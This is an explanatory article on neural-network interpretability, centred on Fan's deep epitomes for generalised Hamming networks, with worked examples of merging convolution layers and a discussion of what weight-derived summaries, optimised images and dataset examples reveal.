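# Interpreting neural networks through epitomes, feature images and rules: what they reveal and what they do not

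## Background: units, features and the ways to summarise them

An artificial neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through a series of layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone who has a trained network can look up every weight, but it is almost impossible to work out what the network will do by reading millions of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work, therefore condense a network, or part of one, into something a person can understand, such as a pattern, a picture, a few examples or a written rule. Every such summary leaves something out, and a useful test is whether a person who has seen it can predict how the network responds to an input that the summary does not show.

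### One small filter

A filter with two weights can illustrate most of the vocabulary. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses an image six pixels high and eight wide. The four middle columns are black (0) and the outer ones are white (1). The filter, or kernel, has the weights 1 and −1. It multiplies two side-by-side pixels by these weights, adds the products and moves one pixel along. From left to right, the sum is 0 where the two pixels match, 1 where white changes to black and −1 where black changes to white, so every row of the output reads 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0. When the image is turned on its side, all its edges run horizontally and the filter gives 0 everywhere.

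The output numbers are activations, and the grid they form is a feature map. A convolution layer contains many such filters, each with its own weights and its own bias, a constant that the layer adds to every sum. Each filter produces one channel of output, and the next layer takes these channels as its input. "Unit" means either a single neuron or a whole channel. A channel's response is a map, and *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) suggests using the map's average or maximum when a single number is needed. A feature is the property of the input to which a unit responds, in this case a vertical edge. Units in later layers depend on larger areas of the image. For example, after two layers of 2 × 2 filters, one activation depends on nine pixels.

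Pooling is one of two operations that usually follow a convolution. It slides a window over the feature map and outputs either the largest value or the average at each position. Pooling has no weights. If a window holds 0, 1, 3 and 4, max pooling outputs 4. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* explains the purpose with the edge filter, where the output of a 2 × 2 max-pooling window is still 1 if the edge moves by a pixel.

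The other operation is the activation function, most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged (ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)). It turns the row 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0 into 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the unit now responds to edges from white to black but not from black to white. A unit is "on" if its sum is above zero and "off" otherwise.

### Why layers collapse, and why a ReLU prevents it

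An affine map is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A convolution layer without its ReLU is an affine map, and two affine maps in a row make a third. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons* gives the proof in one line. If the first layer computes xW₁ + b₁ and the second applies W₂ and b₂ to the result, then

(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂ = x(W₁W₂) + (b₁W₂ + b₂).

Two linear layers with no activation function between them give the same output as a single layer with weights W₁W₂ and bias b₁W₂ + b₂, and any number of such layers can be reduced to one in the same way. The textbook presents this as a drawback because the extra layers add nothing, but it would be ideal for summarising the network, since one pattern would represent the whole stack.

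Applying the edge filter twice produces such a merged pattern. The first application turns three pixels x₁, x₂, x₃ into x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃. The second turns those two numbers into x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃, so the two layers merge into the single pattern (1, −2, 1).

With a ReLU after the first layer, the output is max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₃), and the merged pattern is no longer reliable. For the pixels 1, 0, 0 it still gives the right answer, 1. For the pixels 0, 0, 1 it also gives 1, while the network gives 0. The correct pattern depends on which of the two first-layer units are on, and the pixels decide that:

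| Pixels | Units on | Pattern that gives the output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > x₃ | both | (1, −2, 1) |
| x₁ > x₂ and x₂ ≤ x₃ | first only | (1, −1, 0) |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ > x₃ | second only | (0, −1, 1) |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ ≤ x₃ | neither | (0, 0, 0) |

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write out the same thing for a network of any depth. Between each pair of weight matrices they place a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Once the input has fixed these ones and zeros, the product is a single affine map. All inputs with the same on-off settings lie in one region with flat sides, so the network is exactly affine inside that region. This description also covers convolution and both kinds of pooling.

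So a ReLU network has an exact summary, one pattern per region, but there are far too many regions to read. Two units allow four on-off settings and thirty allow more than a billion, though not all of them need occur. *REALM* (2026) groups regions into a few regimes on which the network is roughly affine, which makes the summary easier to read but loses some accuracy. *Deep Epitome for Unravelling Generalized Hamming Network* (Fan, 2017) instead uses a kind of network that can work without ReLUs, so that its convolution layers merge into one bank of patterns, the "deep epitome".

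### Where the word "epitome" comes from

The term "epitome" is older than its use for neural networks. *Epitomic Analysis of Appearance and Shape* (Jojic, Frey and Kannan, 2003) gave the name to a miniature of an image that holds its characteristic textures and shapes. A smooth mapping links the image's pixels to places in the miniature, and the two together are enough to reconstruct the image. Several related images, such as successive frames of a video, can share one epitome and differ only in their mappings.

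*Video Epitomes* (Cheung, Frey and Jojic, 2007) describes how a program learns an epitome from a video. The program draws many small blocks from the video and works out how well each block fits at every position in the epitome. It then resets each epitome pixel to a weighted average of the block pixels mapped to it, and repeats the process. For a clip of a toy car driving around a mat, the epitomes were more than 20 times smaller than the clip. Because the model describes how to generate a video from its epitome, Cheung and colleagues could use it to fill in dropped frames and remove unwanted objects.

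*Deep Epitomic Convolutional Neural Networks* (Papandreou, 2014) brought epitomes into neural networks. Each epitome in the first layer is 12 × 12 pixels and contains many overlapping 8 × 8 filters. For each image patch, the layer keeps the best match within each epitome, which replaces max pooling. The network learned its epitomes by training to classify images, and it did not reconstruct images from them. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the network's five best guesses missed the true label 13.6% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a similar network with max pooling.

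Fan chose the name "deep epitome" because the merged patterns reminded him of the 2003 miniatures. Both are templates that one compares with pieces of an input. A deep epitome reproduces a layer's response to an image, but it has no mapping back to the pixels, so it cannot reconstruct the image as a 2003 miniature can. It also comes from weights rather than from patches of pictures. It is not a miniature in the old sense, because merging layers makes the pattern longer than the filters that went into it, just as (1, −1) grew into (1, −2, 1) above.

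### Three kinds of summary

A weight-derived summary is a pattern computed from the trained weights alone, without supplying an input or searching for one. Examples are the deep epitome and the plain picture of a first-layer filter. Computing such a summary requires algebra that is valid for the network and access to its weights.

An optimised image is an input that a program synthesises to make a chosen unit respond strongly. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, compares the procedure to training, except that the program keeps the weights fixed and changes the image step by step to raise the unit's activation. This requires a working copy of the network for computing gradients, but no collection of images. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the aim as finding out what a network, or a part of it, responds to.

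A dataset example is a real input, picked from a collection because it activates the unit strongly. Finding one requires the collection and a record of the activations, but not the weights. According to the survey, the space of possible images is so vast that any given dataset may lack many that would activate the unit. A single example can also mislead. Bykov and colleagues ran ImageNet's validation images through ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and looked at the output for "Siberian husky". The image with the highest score belonged to the class "dogsled" and showed several dogs, and snowy backgrounds also seemed to raise the score. Bykov and colleagues prefer to divide the dataset into blocks and take the image with the strongest activation from each, which gives a range of examples.

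A single neuron in a language model is often a poor unit to summarise, because the model represents more features than it has dimensions and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained on a model's activations, that rewrites them as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes an encoder that turns the activations x into a long list of feature strengths, z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc), most of them zero on any given input, and a decoder that rebuilds the activations as x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec.

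SAE features also need summaries. Researchers usually collect the passages of text that activate a feature most (dataset examples) and have a language model describe what they share. Liu and Deng instead use the weights. They multiply a feature's row of W_dec by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next words, which gives the words that the feature makes more likely. For one feature of Google's Gemma-2-9B model, the list begins with "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Averaged over layers, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models gave lists coherent enough to pass Liu and Deng's criteria. That share depends on the cut-offs they chose, but many features evidently have no coherent list of words.

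### What counts as using data

Researchers disagree about whether an optimised image depends on data. Fan holds that it does. He says almost all visualisation methods probe a network through inputs, whether they record how neurons react to sample images or search for an image that yields a desired activation. He asks how far conclusions from such inputs carry over to new ones, and offers the deep epitome as a summary that does not raise this question in the same way, because it is made without any input. Bykov and colleagues call dataset examples "data-aware" and optimised images "data-agnostic", because the search for optimised images starts without an existing dataset.

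Both usages are consistent, and they address different concerns. The second is the practical one for someone who has a model but not its training data, because they can still make optimised images. Fan is concerned with inference. An optimised image is one input among all possible inputs, and a unit's strong response to it does not show how the unit responds to others.

Neither usage means that the weights are independent of data. After presenting the hand-made edge filter, the textbook chapter has a program learn it. The program starts with random weights and corrects them ten times by comparing its output with the desired one. One run ended with weights of 1.04 and −0.93, another with 0.99 and −0.99. Different training examples would have produced a different filter. "Data-independent" therefore describes how someone makes a summary, even though its contents still come from the training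 data.

*Weight Oracles* (2026) gives a practical reason to read weights. It argues that methods based on activations cannot detect a hidden behaviour unless the investigator knows which inputs to try. For example, a backdoor is a behaviour that only a planted trigger sets off, so no dataset example will reveal it if no image in the collection contains the trigger. The same paper cites work from 2020 by Unterthiner and colleagues, who predicted the performance of trained networks from statistics of their weights, without running any inputs, and accounted for at least 98% of the variation. They needed a statistical model to do this, and a person could not have made the same predictions by looking at the weights.

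### Predicting the response to a new input

The edge filter passes the prediction test easily, because anyone who knows that the weights are 1 and −1 and that a ReLU follows can work out the response to any two pixels. Someone who has only a dataset example, such as a photograph of a white wall with a dark doorway to its right, can't tell whether the unit detects "vertical edges", "white to the left of black" or "doorways". The guess "vertical edges" fails on an edge from black to white, and "doorways" fails on most of the images that activate the unit.

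*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies a test of this sort to language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. For each remaining weight, the method proposes a short explanation of when that weight should matter, then checks it on text that was not used to produce it. The explanation must account for the weight's effect and be narrow enough to be wrong, since otherwise "active on any text" would always pass.

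A summary is faithful if it matches what the network computes, whether or not it is easy to read. The full list of patterns for a large ReLU network is perfectly faithful but useless to a human reader. A picture can be easy to read but unfaithful, and leave people confident in a wrong prediction.

The kind of new input also matters. Hein and colleagues used their region-by-region description to prove that, under a mild condition on the weights, scaling up almost any input far enough makes a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class approach 100%. Their theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have an upper limit, but it is a reason for caution about inputs far from the training data. Someone who can predict a unit's responses to ordinary photographs may be unable to predict its responses to noise.

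## Merging layers into one pattern: how a deep epitome is computed

A deep epitome is the result of merging all the convolution layers of a network, in the same way that two edge filters were merged into (1, −2, 1). Fan computes it for generalised Hamming networks (GHNs), in which a formula sets the bias of every neuron. The computation uses only addition and multiplication, and a network with two layers and four weights is enough to show every step.

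### The generalised Hamming distance

The Hamming distance between two strings of bits is the number of places in which they differ. For two single bits it is the exclusive-or (XOR), which is 0 if the bits agree and 1 if they don't. Fan (2017), in *Revisit Fuzzy Neural Network*, extended this to all real numbers with the formula

a ⊕ b = a + b − 2ab

and called the result the generalised Hamming distance (GHD). Between 0 and 1 it has a simple reading as a probability. If two independent bits equal 1 with probabilities a and b, then they differ with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), which is a + b − 2ab. Designers of networks built from logic gates still use the formula for this reason, and *Differentiable Logic Gate Networks for Low-Latency EEG Classification on Edge Devices* (2026) lists it as the smooth version of XOR. Outside that range the probabilities make no sense, but the algebra still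 works, and a GHN's weights can be any real numbers.

The operation ⊕ gives the same result in either order. It is also associative, so (a ⊕ b) ⊕ c = a ⊕ (b ⊕ c), and the merger depends on this. A weight of 0 leaves an input x unchanged (0 ⊕ x = x), a weight of 1 flips it (1 ⊕ x = 1 − x), and a weight of 0.5 erases it (0.5 ⊕ x = 0.5). In general, w ⊕ x = w + (1 − 2w)x, so an input's influence depends on how far its weight is from 0.5, rather than from 0 as in an ordinary filter.

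"Distance" is a loose name, because a number's GHD from itself is usually not zero. For example, 0.2 ⊕ 0.2 = 0.32, while 0.2 ⊕ 0 = 0.2. Among pixel values from 0 to 1, the closest match to a weight of 0.2 is therefore 0, and the closest match to 0.9 is 1. To show the ideal input, a picture of a GHN's weights needs each value rounded to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

### The bias rule

An ordinary neuron with L weights computes w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the products of weights and inputs, and training finds the constant b. In a GHN the bias follows a rule instead:

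b = −½(Σw + Σx)

The sum of the GHDs between weights and inputs is Σw + Σx − 2w·x. Multiplying it by −½ gives w·x − ½(Σw + Σx), which is exactly w·x + b. The neuron's output is therefore the negative of the mean GHD between its weights and its input, times the fixed factor L/2. With weights 0.2 and 0.9 and inputs 1 and 0, for instance, the two GHDs are 0.8 and 0.9 and their mean is 0.85. The usual route gives w·x = 0.2 and b = −½(1.1 + 1) = −1.05, so the output is −0.85. (The factor L/2 is 1 here.)

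A bias that contains Σx looks odd, since it changes with every input. Regrouping the terms removes the oddity:

w·x + b = Σ(w − ½)x − ½Σw

So a GHN neuron is an ordinary neuron with each weight lowered by ½ and a constant bias of −½Σw, which makes it an affine map of its input.

Fan arrived at the rule while trying to explain batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a layer's activations during training, using extra learned parameters. He conjectured that it works by approximating this bias. In the first layer of a digit classifier, outputs under batch normalisation and under his rule had a correlation of 0.97 over the course of training. In the conference reviews published with the paper (NIPS, 2017), one reviewer called it beautiful, and another could not see how its argument explained batch normalisation at all. The derivation of the deep epitome uses only the rule, so it does not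 depend on whether the conjecture is correct.

By definition, a GHN layer outputs the mean GHD itself, without the minus sign and the factor L/2, and the epitome calculations follow the same convention.

### Why Fan drops the ReLU

In a GHN the ReLU takes the form max(0, 0.5 − h), where h is the mean GHD, so it outputs 0 when h is above 0.5. Fan objected that the ReLU discards large distances, though a strong mismatch is as informative as a strong match, and that it lets values near 0.5, which carry the least information, misdirect training. He proposed instead a double threshold that erases every value within r of 0.5 by setting it to 0.5. With r = 0 the threshold does nothing and the layer stays affine.

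Fan then compared networks with and without the threshold. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a four-layer GHN reached 99.0% accuracy, and switching the threshold off made no significant difference. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, sets of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, a six-layer GHN reached 89.3% and 60.1%. The threshold affected training speed on these two sets, where tuning r for each filter cut the number of training steps needed for a given accuracy by a factor of 10 to 100. In the epitome paper, Fan notes that the CIFAR networks took longer to train without ReLUs but reached almost the same accuracy. He concludes that ReLUs are not essential to a GHN and studies only networks without them.

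Good accuracy with the threshold off does not establish that a fully affine network would do as well. The networks in these experiments also contained pooling layers, and pooling that takes the maximum is non-linear. A network with no non-linearity can do no better than a single affine layer, which classifies photographs poorly. Fan used average pooling, which is affine, in the networks whose epitomes he computed.

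His other reason for dropping the ReLU has nothing to do with accuracy. Without it, the weights alone determine the combined pattern.

### Sums and counts

The second layer of a network receives only the sum or mean of the GHDs that the first layer computed. Merging the layers therefore requires computing the second layer's result without the individual GHDs. Fan proves that the sum and the number of GHDs are enough.

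Suppose that one group of s numbers has the sum g, and another group of s′ numbers has the sum g′. Taking the GHD of every number in the first group with every number in the second gives s·s′ terms. Each number in the first group occurs s′ times and each number in the second occurs s times, so the terms add up to s′g + sg′ − 2gg′. Fan writes the same quantity as

g ⊕ g′ + (s′ − 1)g + (s − 1)g′

He therefore defines an epitome as a list of pairs (g, s), where g is a sum of GHD terms and s is the number of terms. Plain filters and inputs are epitomes whose counts are all 1. To merge two epitomes, one combines every entry of the first with every entry of the second, computing the new sum by the formula above and the new count as s·s′. One then adds up the results that belong to the same position.

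### An example with four weights

Let the first layer have the filter a = (0.2, 0.9) and the second the filter b = (0.1, 0.6), with one channel throughout. All counts are 1 at the start, so the formula reduces to the plain GHD, and there are four values to compute:

| | b₁ = 0.1 | b₂ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ = 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| a₂ = 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.42 |

The weight b₂ acts on the first-layer output one step to the right of the one b₁ acts on, so a₁ under b₂ falls on the same pixel as a₂ under b₁. The values 0.56 and 0.82 are therefore both added at the middle position, and the merged epitome has the sums 0.26, 1.38 and 0.42 with the counts 1, 2 and 1.

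We now run the layers one after the other on the input x = (1, 0, 1). The first layer compares the weights (0.2, 0.9) with the pixels 1, 0 to get 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, and with the pixels 0, 1 to get 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Each sum has two terms, so the second layer receives the pairs (1.7, 2) and (0.3, 2). Combining the first pair with b₁ = 0.1 gives 1.7 ⊕ 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.56, and combining the second with b₂ = 0.6 gives 0.3 ⊕ 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.14. The total is 2.70 over 4 terms, a mean of 0.675.

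The merged epitome gives the same answer in one step:

| Pixel | Epitome entry | New sum | New count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.26, 1) | 0.74 | 1 |
| 0 | (1.38, 2) | 1.38 | 2 |
| 1 | (0.42, 1) | 0.58 | 1 |
| Total | | 2.70 | 4 |

A running GHN would pass on means and keep no counts. Its first layer would output 0.85 and 0.15, and its second layer would average 0.85 ⊕ 0.1 = 0.78 and 0.15 ⊕ 0.6 = 0.57, which again gives 0.675.

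The merged pattern still needs its counts, however. Fan also defines a normalised epitome, which divides each sum by its count, giving 0.26, 0.69 and 0.42 in this example. Using these values as an ordinary GHN filter on the same input would give a mean of 0.67 instead of 0.675. The error is small here, but it has a systematic cause. The middle entry represents twice as many terms as the outer ones, and a picture of the normalised values does not show this.

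### The order of the second kernel

The printed formula in Fan's paper contains an error that reverses the second kernel. It places the product of entry n of the first epitome and entry m of the second at position n + (M − m), where M is the length of the second. For the filters above, the formula gives the sums 0.56, 0.68 and 0.82. For the input (1, 0, 1), it gives a total of 1.30 over 4 terms, or a mean of 0.325, whereas running the layers in sequence gives 0.675.

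The slip comes from two meanings of "convolution". In mathematics, convolution flips one of two lists before sliding it along the other. A convolution layer slides its filter without flipping it, which mathematicians call cross-correlation. Kohn, Merkh and colleagues (2021) point out this difference in *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* and derive how two such layers combine. If entries are numbered from 0 and both filters move one pixel at a time, entry m of the merged filter is the sum of the products of entry j of one filter and entry l of the other for which j + l = m, as in ordinary convolution. Fan's index set is correct for applying a filter to an input, but not for merging two filters.

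Fan's theorem still holds after the correction. A diagram in the paper lists the terms for a three-pixel input and two layers. Where both filters fit completely inside the input, the terms are x₁ ⊕ a₁ ⊕ b₁, x₂ ⊕ a₂ ⊕ b₁, x₂ ⊕ a₁ ⊕ b₂ and x₃ ⊕ a₂ ⊕ b₂. Collecting them by pixel gives a₁ ⊕ b₁ for the first pixel, a₂ ⊕ b₁ and a₁ ⊕ b₂ for the second, and a₂ ⊕ b₂ for the third, which is the merger in ordinary order. Fan also describes the merging operation as commutative, which is also true only in ordinary order. With the printed index set, swapping the two filters reverses the result.

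### From two filters to a whole network

A real layer has many filters, and each filter has one set of weights for every channel of its input. Fan calls this collection a bank of epitomes. To merge two banks, one merges the two kernels on every path from an input channel through a first-layer filter to a second-layer filter. One then combines the paths that share an input channel and a second-layer filter, adding their sums and counts separately. If the example had 32 first-layer filters instead of one, the counts in the merged epitome would be 32, 64 and 32.

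Merging layers removes the intermediate channels. *DepthShrinker* (2022), a method for making networks faster, relies on the same property of ordinary linear layers: the merged layer has the input channels of the first layer and the output channels of the last. A fifth-layer filter normally has weights for dozens of abstract channels, but its epitome has only three, one each for red, green and blue, so it can be printed as a small colour picture.

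Merging is associative, so the order in which one combines the layers does not matter. Running an input x through layers A and B, (x ⊛ A) ⊛ B, gives the same result as applying the merged bank, x ⊛ (A ⊛ B), where ⊛ stands for the epitome operation. Repeating the step for each further layer leads to Fan's main result, Theorem 10: a GHN consisting of several convolution layers is equivalent to a single bank of epitomes, the deep epitome, which one obtains by merging the layers' banks one after another. If the filters have lengths L_a, L_b, …, L_z, the deep epitome has the length

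L_a + (L_b − 1) + … + (L_z − 1)

Two filters of length 2 merge into one of length 2 + 1 = 3, as in the example. In two dimensions the formula applies to each side, so two 3 × 3 filters merge into a 5 × 5 filter, and three merge into a 7 × 7 filter. The merged filter is the same size as the image area the unit depends on.

The theorem covers filters that move one pixel at a time. Many networks use a larger step, or stride, which makes the pattern grow faster. Kohn and colleagues give the pattern's length for two layers as k₁ + (k₂ − 1)s₁, where k₁ and k₂ are the filter lengths and s₁ is the first layer's stride. If the first filter in the example moved two pixels at a time, no two terms would share a position, and the epitome would have four entries (0.26, 0.82, 0.56 and 0.42), each with a count of 1. Fan's networks include layers with stride 2, whose kernels he resized to twice their length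 before merging.

### A change of variable

The merging formula looks like a special kind of arithmetic, but a short derivation that goes beyond Fan's turns it into ordinary convolution. Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the identity

1 − 2(a ⊕ b) = (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b)

We call 1 − 2a the signed value of a. It is 1 when a is 0, −1 when a is 1, and 0 when a is 0.5. The signed value of the GHD of two numbers is the product of their signed values. For bits, this is the rule that equal signs multiply to plus and different signs to minus.

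An epitome entry (g, s) is a sum of s terms, so the sum of the terms' signed values is s − 2g. When two entries merge, every term of one meets every term of the other, and the signed sums multiply:

s·s′ − 2g″ = (s − 2g)(s′ − 2g′)

Solving for the new sum g″ gives s′g + sg′ − 2gg′, which is Fan's rule. To merge two epitomes, one can therefore use ordinary convolution to combine their signed sums and, separately, their counts, and convert back at the end.

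In the example, the signed filters are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, −0.2). Their convolution has the entries 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, 0.6 × (−0.2) + (−0.8) × 0.8 = −0.76, and (−0.8) × (−0.2) = 0.16. The counts are 1, 2 and 1, so the sums are (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, (2 + 0.76)/2 = 1.38 and (1 − 0.16)/2 = 0.42, as before. The merged filter's response to the signed input (−1, 1, −1) is −0.48 − 0.76 − 0.16 = −1.40. Converting back gives (4 + 1.40)/2 = 2.70 over 4 terms.

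In signed values a GHN without thresholds is a stack of plain filters with no bias and no activation function. Mathematicians call this a linear convolutional network, and Kohn and colleagues describe it as well known that a composition of convolutions is again a convolution. Fan describes his operation as non-linear, on the grounds that x ⊕ (y + z) differs from x ⊕ y + x ⊕ z. That is correct in the strict sense, in which a linear map may not add a constant. But once training has fixed the weights, each layer is affine in its input, which is all that a merger needs. (Layers that multiply two functions of the same input together are different, and their patterns need other methods.)

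### What the merged pattern leaves out

The signed merger is ordinary convolution, so results about linear convolutional networks also apply to deep epitomes. Kohn and colleagues treat each filter as the coefficients of a polynomial, so merging filters means multiplying polynomials. The example becomes (0.6 − 0.8t)(0.8 − 0.2t) = 0.48 − 0.76t + 0.16t².

A deep epitome describes what a stack of layers computes, but it does not determine what each layer contributes, because different layers can produce the same epitome. Diederen, Rauhut and Terstiege (2026), in *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks*, note that multiplying one filter by any non-zero number and dividing another by the same number leaves the merged filter unchanged. In the example, doubling the first signed filter and halving the second gives a GHN with the weights (−0.1, 1.3) and (0.3, 0.55)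 instead of (0.2, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.6), but every entry of the deep epitome stays the same.

Some stacks of layers cannot produce certain patterns. Kohn and colleagues use the smallest case, two single-channel filters of length 2. The merged filter (A, B, C) must satisfy B² ≥ 4AC, because the polynomial with these coefficients has to split into two real factors. The signed pattern (1, 0, 1), which uses the two outer pixels and ignores the middle one, violates this condition, so no such pair of layers can produce it. A second filter in the first layer makes this pattern possible, because the network can then add two products. For single-channel filters with stride 1, Kohn and colleagues prove that the layers can produce every pattern of the right length if and only if at most one filter has an even length.

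### Merging layers in ordinary networks

Engineers also merge layers, usually to make a network run faster. Ordinary networks have ReLUs, so engineers must first choose which ones to remove. Kim, El Halabi and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *LayerMerge*: remove the activation functions that matter least, train the network a little more, and convolve the neighbouring kernels into one. They give the same length formula as Fan and regard the growth in kernel size as the method's main drawback. Two 3 × 3 kernels have 18 weights for each pair of channels, but the merged 5 × 5 kernel has 25. Three 3 × 3 kernels have 27, but the merged 7 × 7 kernel has 49. The larger kernel can cancel much of the speedup from merging, so they also remove some convolution layers.

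Fan suggests that extracting deep features in one step could greatly reduce computation in networks of over 100 layers. A hundred 3 × 3 layers would merge into a pattern 201 pixels wide, with 40,401 weights for each pair of channels, compared with 900 in the separate layers. Merging down to three colour channels offsets part of this increase, since the intermediate layers may have hundreds of channels. But the pattern would still be wider than many of the images researchers use.

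Padding can also make the merged pattern wrong near the border. Many networks surround each layer's input with zeros so that the feature map does not shrink. Suppose two layers both use the filter (1, 1, 1), with one zero of padding on each side, and the input is 1, 0, 0. The first layer outputs 1, 1, 0, and the second layer's first output is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The merged filter is (1, 2, 3, 2, 1), which gives 3 when centred on the first pixel. The extra 1 comes from a first-layer response just outside the border, which the network replaces with a zero. The two layers together are still one affine map, but a single sliding pattern cannot represent it because the map treats pixels near the border differently. Fan's derivation avoids the problem by letting each layer's output grow, so that nothing is cut off between layers.

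Shulzhenko, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *From Deep to Shallow*, report that when the second layer uses padding, there is no known formula for a merged kernel that works for every input, so they train a replacement layer instead. They compared the two methods on a case where the formula does apply, the image classifier ResNet18 with three of its activation functions removed. On CIFAR10, the exact 5 × 5 kernels gave an accuracy of 91.61%. Trained 3 × 3 kernels reached 90.61% when the training only matched the outputs of the replaced layers, and 91.28% when it also took the network's final predictions into account. The trained kernels are nearly as accurate, but Shulzhenko and colleagues fitted them to images rather than deriving them from the original weights, so nothing guarantees that they behave like the original layers on other kinds of images.

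### What Theorem 10 establishes

Within the convolution layers of a GHN without thresholds, a deep epitome's merged pattern and counts give a unit's exact response to every possible input. This holds even for noise and for images unlike anything in the training data.

The layers can be merged because there is no non-linearity between them. Any stack of affine convolutions merges, whatever the values of its constant biases, as the one-line proof for two linear layers already showed. Fan writes that only GHNs that strictly follow the bias rule allow layers to combine, but the rule isn't necessary for this. The merged layer consists of a pattern and one constant for each unit. The bias rule is convenient because it makes the constants part of the pattern, and the result keeps the form of a distance between an input and a template.

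Fan also calls Theorem 10 a constructive version of the universal approximation theorem, because it turns a trained deep network into a single wide layer. The universal approximation theorem, proved around 1990, states that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function if the layer is wide enough and has a non-linear activation. The comparison fails because the merged layer has no such activation. As Diederen and colleagues remark, linear networks can represent only linear functions, and adding a constant does not help much. For any affine function f of two pixels, f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) equals f(0, 0) + f(1, 1), so f cannot be above some cut-off on the first two inputs and below it on the other two, as detecting "exactly one pixel is white" requires. A stack of GHN layers therefore cannot compute the XOR of two inputs, even though each neuron takes a generalised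 XOR of its weights and its inputs.

One NIPS reviewer found it "a little hard to imagine why we want layers of ghd stacked together". The extra layers add no new functions, but they can affect which function training finds. Kohn and colleagues predict from their theory that trained linear stacks will often repeat the same filter in several layers.

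## Deep epitomes of trained networks: what was seen and what was left out

Fan trained three GHNs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and computed their deep epitomes. All three networks use average pooling and have no ReLUs. Their convolution layers extract features, and fully connected layers, in which every unit has a weight for every output of the previous layer, turn those features into class scores. The epitomes cover only the convolution layers.

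### The three networks

| Training set | Kernel widths | Filters in each layer | Epitome widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5, 5, 5 | 32, 32, 128 | 5, 14, 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 64, 64, 256, 256 | 3, 5, 14, 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3, then six of 5 | six of 64, then 128 | 3, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28, 37 |

With three colour channels, each of the 128 epitomes at the last MNIST layer has 23 × 23 × 3 = 1,587 entries.

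The larger epitomes are nearly as big as the images, or bigger. MNIST digits are 28 pixels wide, so a 23 × 23 epitome fits completely inside an image at only 36 positions. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, so a 37 × 37 epitome does not fit at all. Padding can make a merged pattern wrong near the border, so it could affect every response at the last CIFAR-100 layer. Fan's tables do not give the padding.

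The widths also raise a doubt about whether the pictures are exact. Each network has two layers with stride 2, and Fan doubled their kernels, which gives 5 + 9 + 9 = 23 for MNIST. But a stride changes the spacing of a layer's outputs, so it spreads out the weights of later layers. The length formula of Kohn and colleagues gives widths of 5, 9 and 17 for the MNIST network, and 47 instead of 37 for the last CIFAR-100 layer, not counting any separate pooling. If the stride in the tables stands for a pooling step before the layer, the MNIST widths become 5, 14 and 32. Fan's widths match neither calculation. This does not affect Theorem 10, which covers only stride 1, but the pictures from the deeper layers are probably approximations.

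### What the pictures contain

In the third layer of the MNIST network, Fan found arrangements of strokes rather than whole digits, which is not surprising because two more layers separate that layer from the class scores.

Geometric structure appeared early in training. On MNIST it was visible after about 1,000 of 10,000 steps, and the remaining steps mostly refined the details. This does not seem to be special to GHNs. *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (2023) compares two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one without activation functions and a similar one with ReLUs and max pooling. Both learned the statistical structure of the images, but the non-linear network did so later. The paper suggests that the non-linear network was learning other aspects of the images at the same time. Early structure in an epitome may therefore reflect regularities that any linear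 stack picks up from photographs, and it is not evidence that the network classifies them well.

Fan also plotted histograms of the epitome entries. Most entries stayed small throughout training, while a few grew large over thousands of steps and formed the prominent features. "Small" may not mean close to 0 here, because the neutral value in a GHN is 0.5, and Fan says elsewhere in the paper that the unimportant weights stay near 0.5.

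Averaging may explain part of this pattern. An entry in a third-layer MNIST epitome combines 32 × 32 = 1,024 paths through the network, and in signed values each path contributes products of weights. If positive and negative weights are about equally common, most of these products cancel and the average lies near 0.5, whether or not the network has learned anything. A comparison with an untrained network would separate the effect of averaging from that of learning, but the earliest epitomes Fan shows are from step 100.

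### Extracting the features of an image in one step

Applying a deep epitome to an image gives the feature map of a deep layer without computing the earlier layers. For CIFAR-10 images, Fan describes the results as short oriented edges in the first two layers, coloured texture elements ("textons") in the second and third, and rough segmentations in the fourth. He acknowledges that other methods had already extracted similar features. He writes that the features became more discriminative during training but gives no measurement of this.

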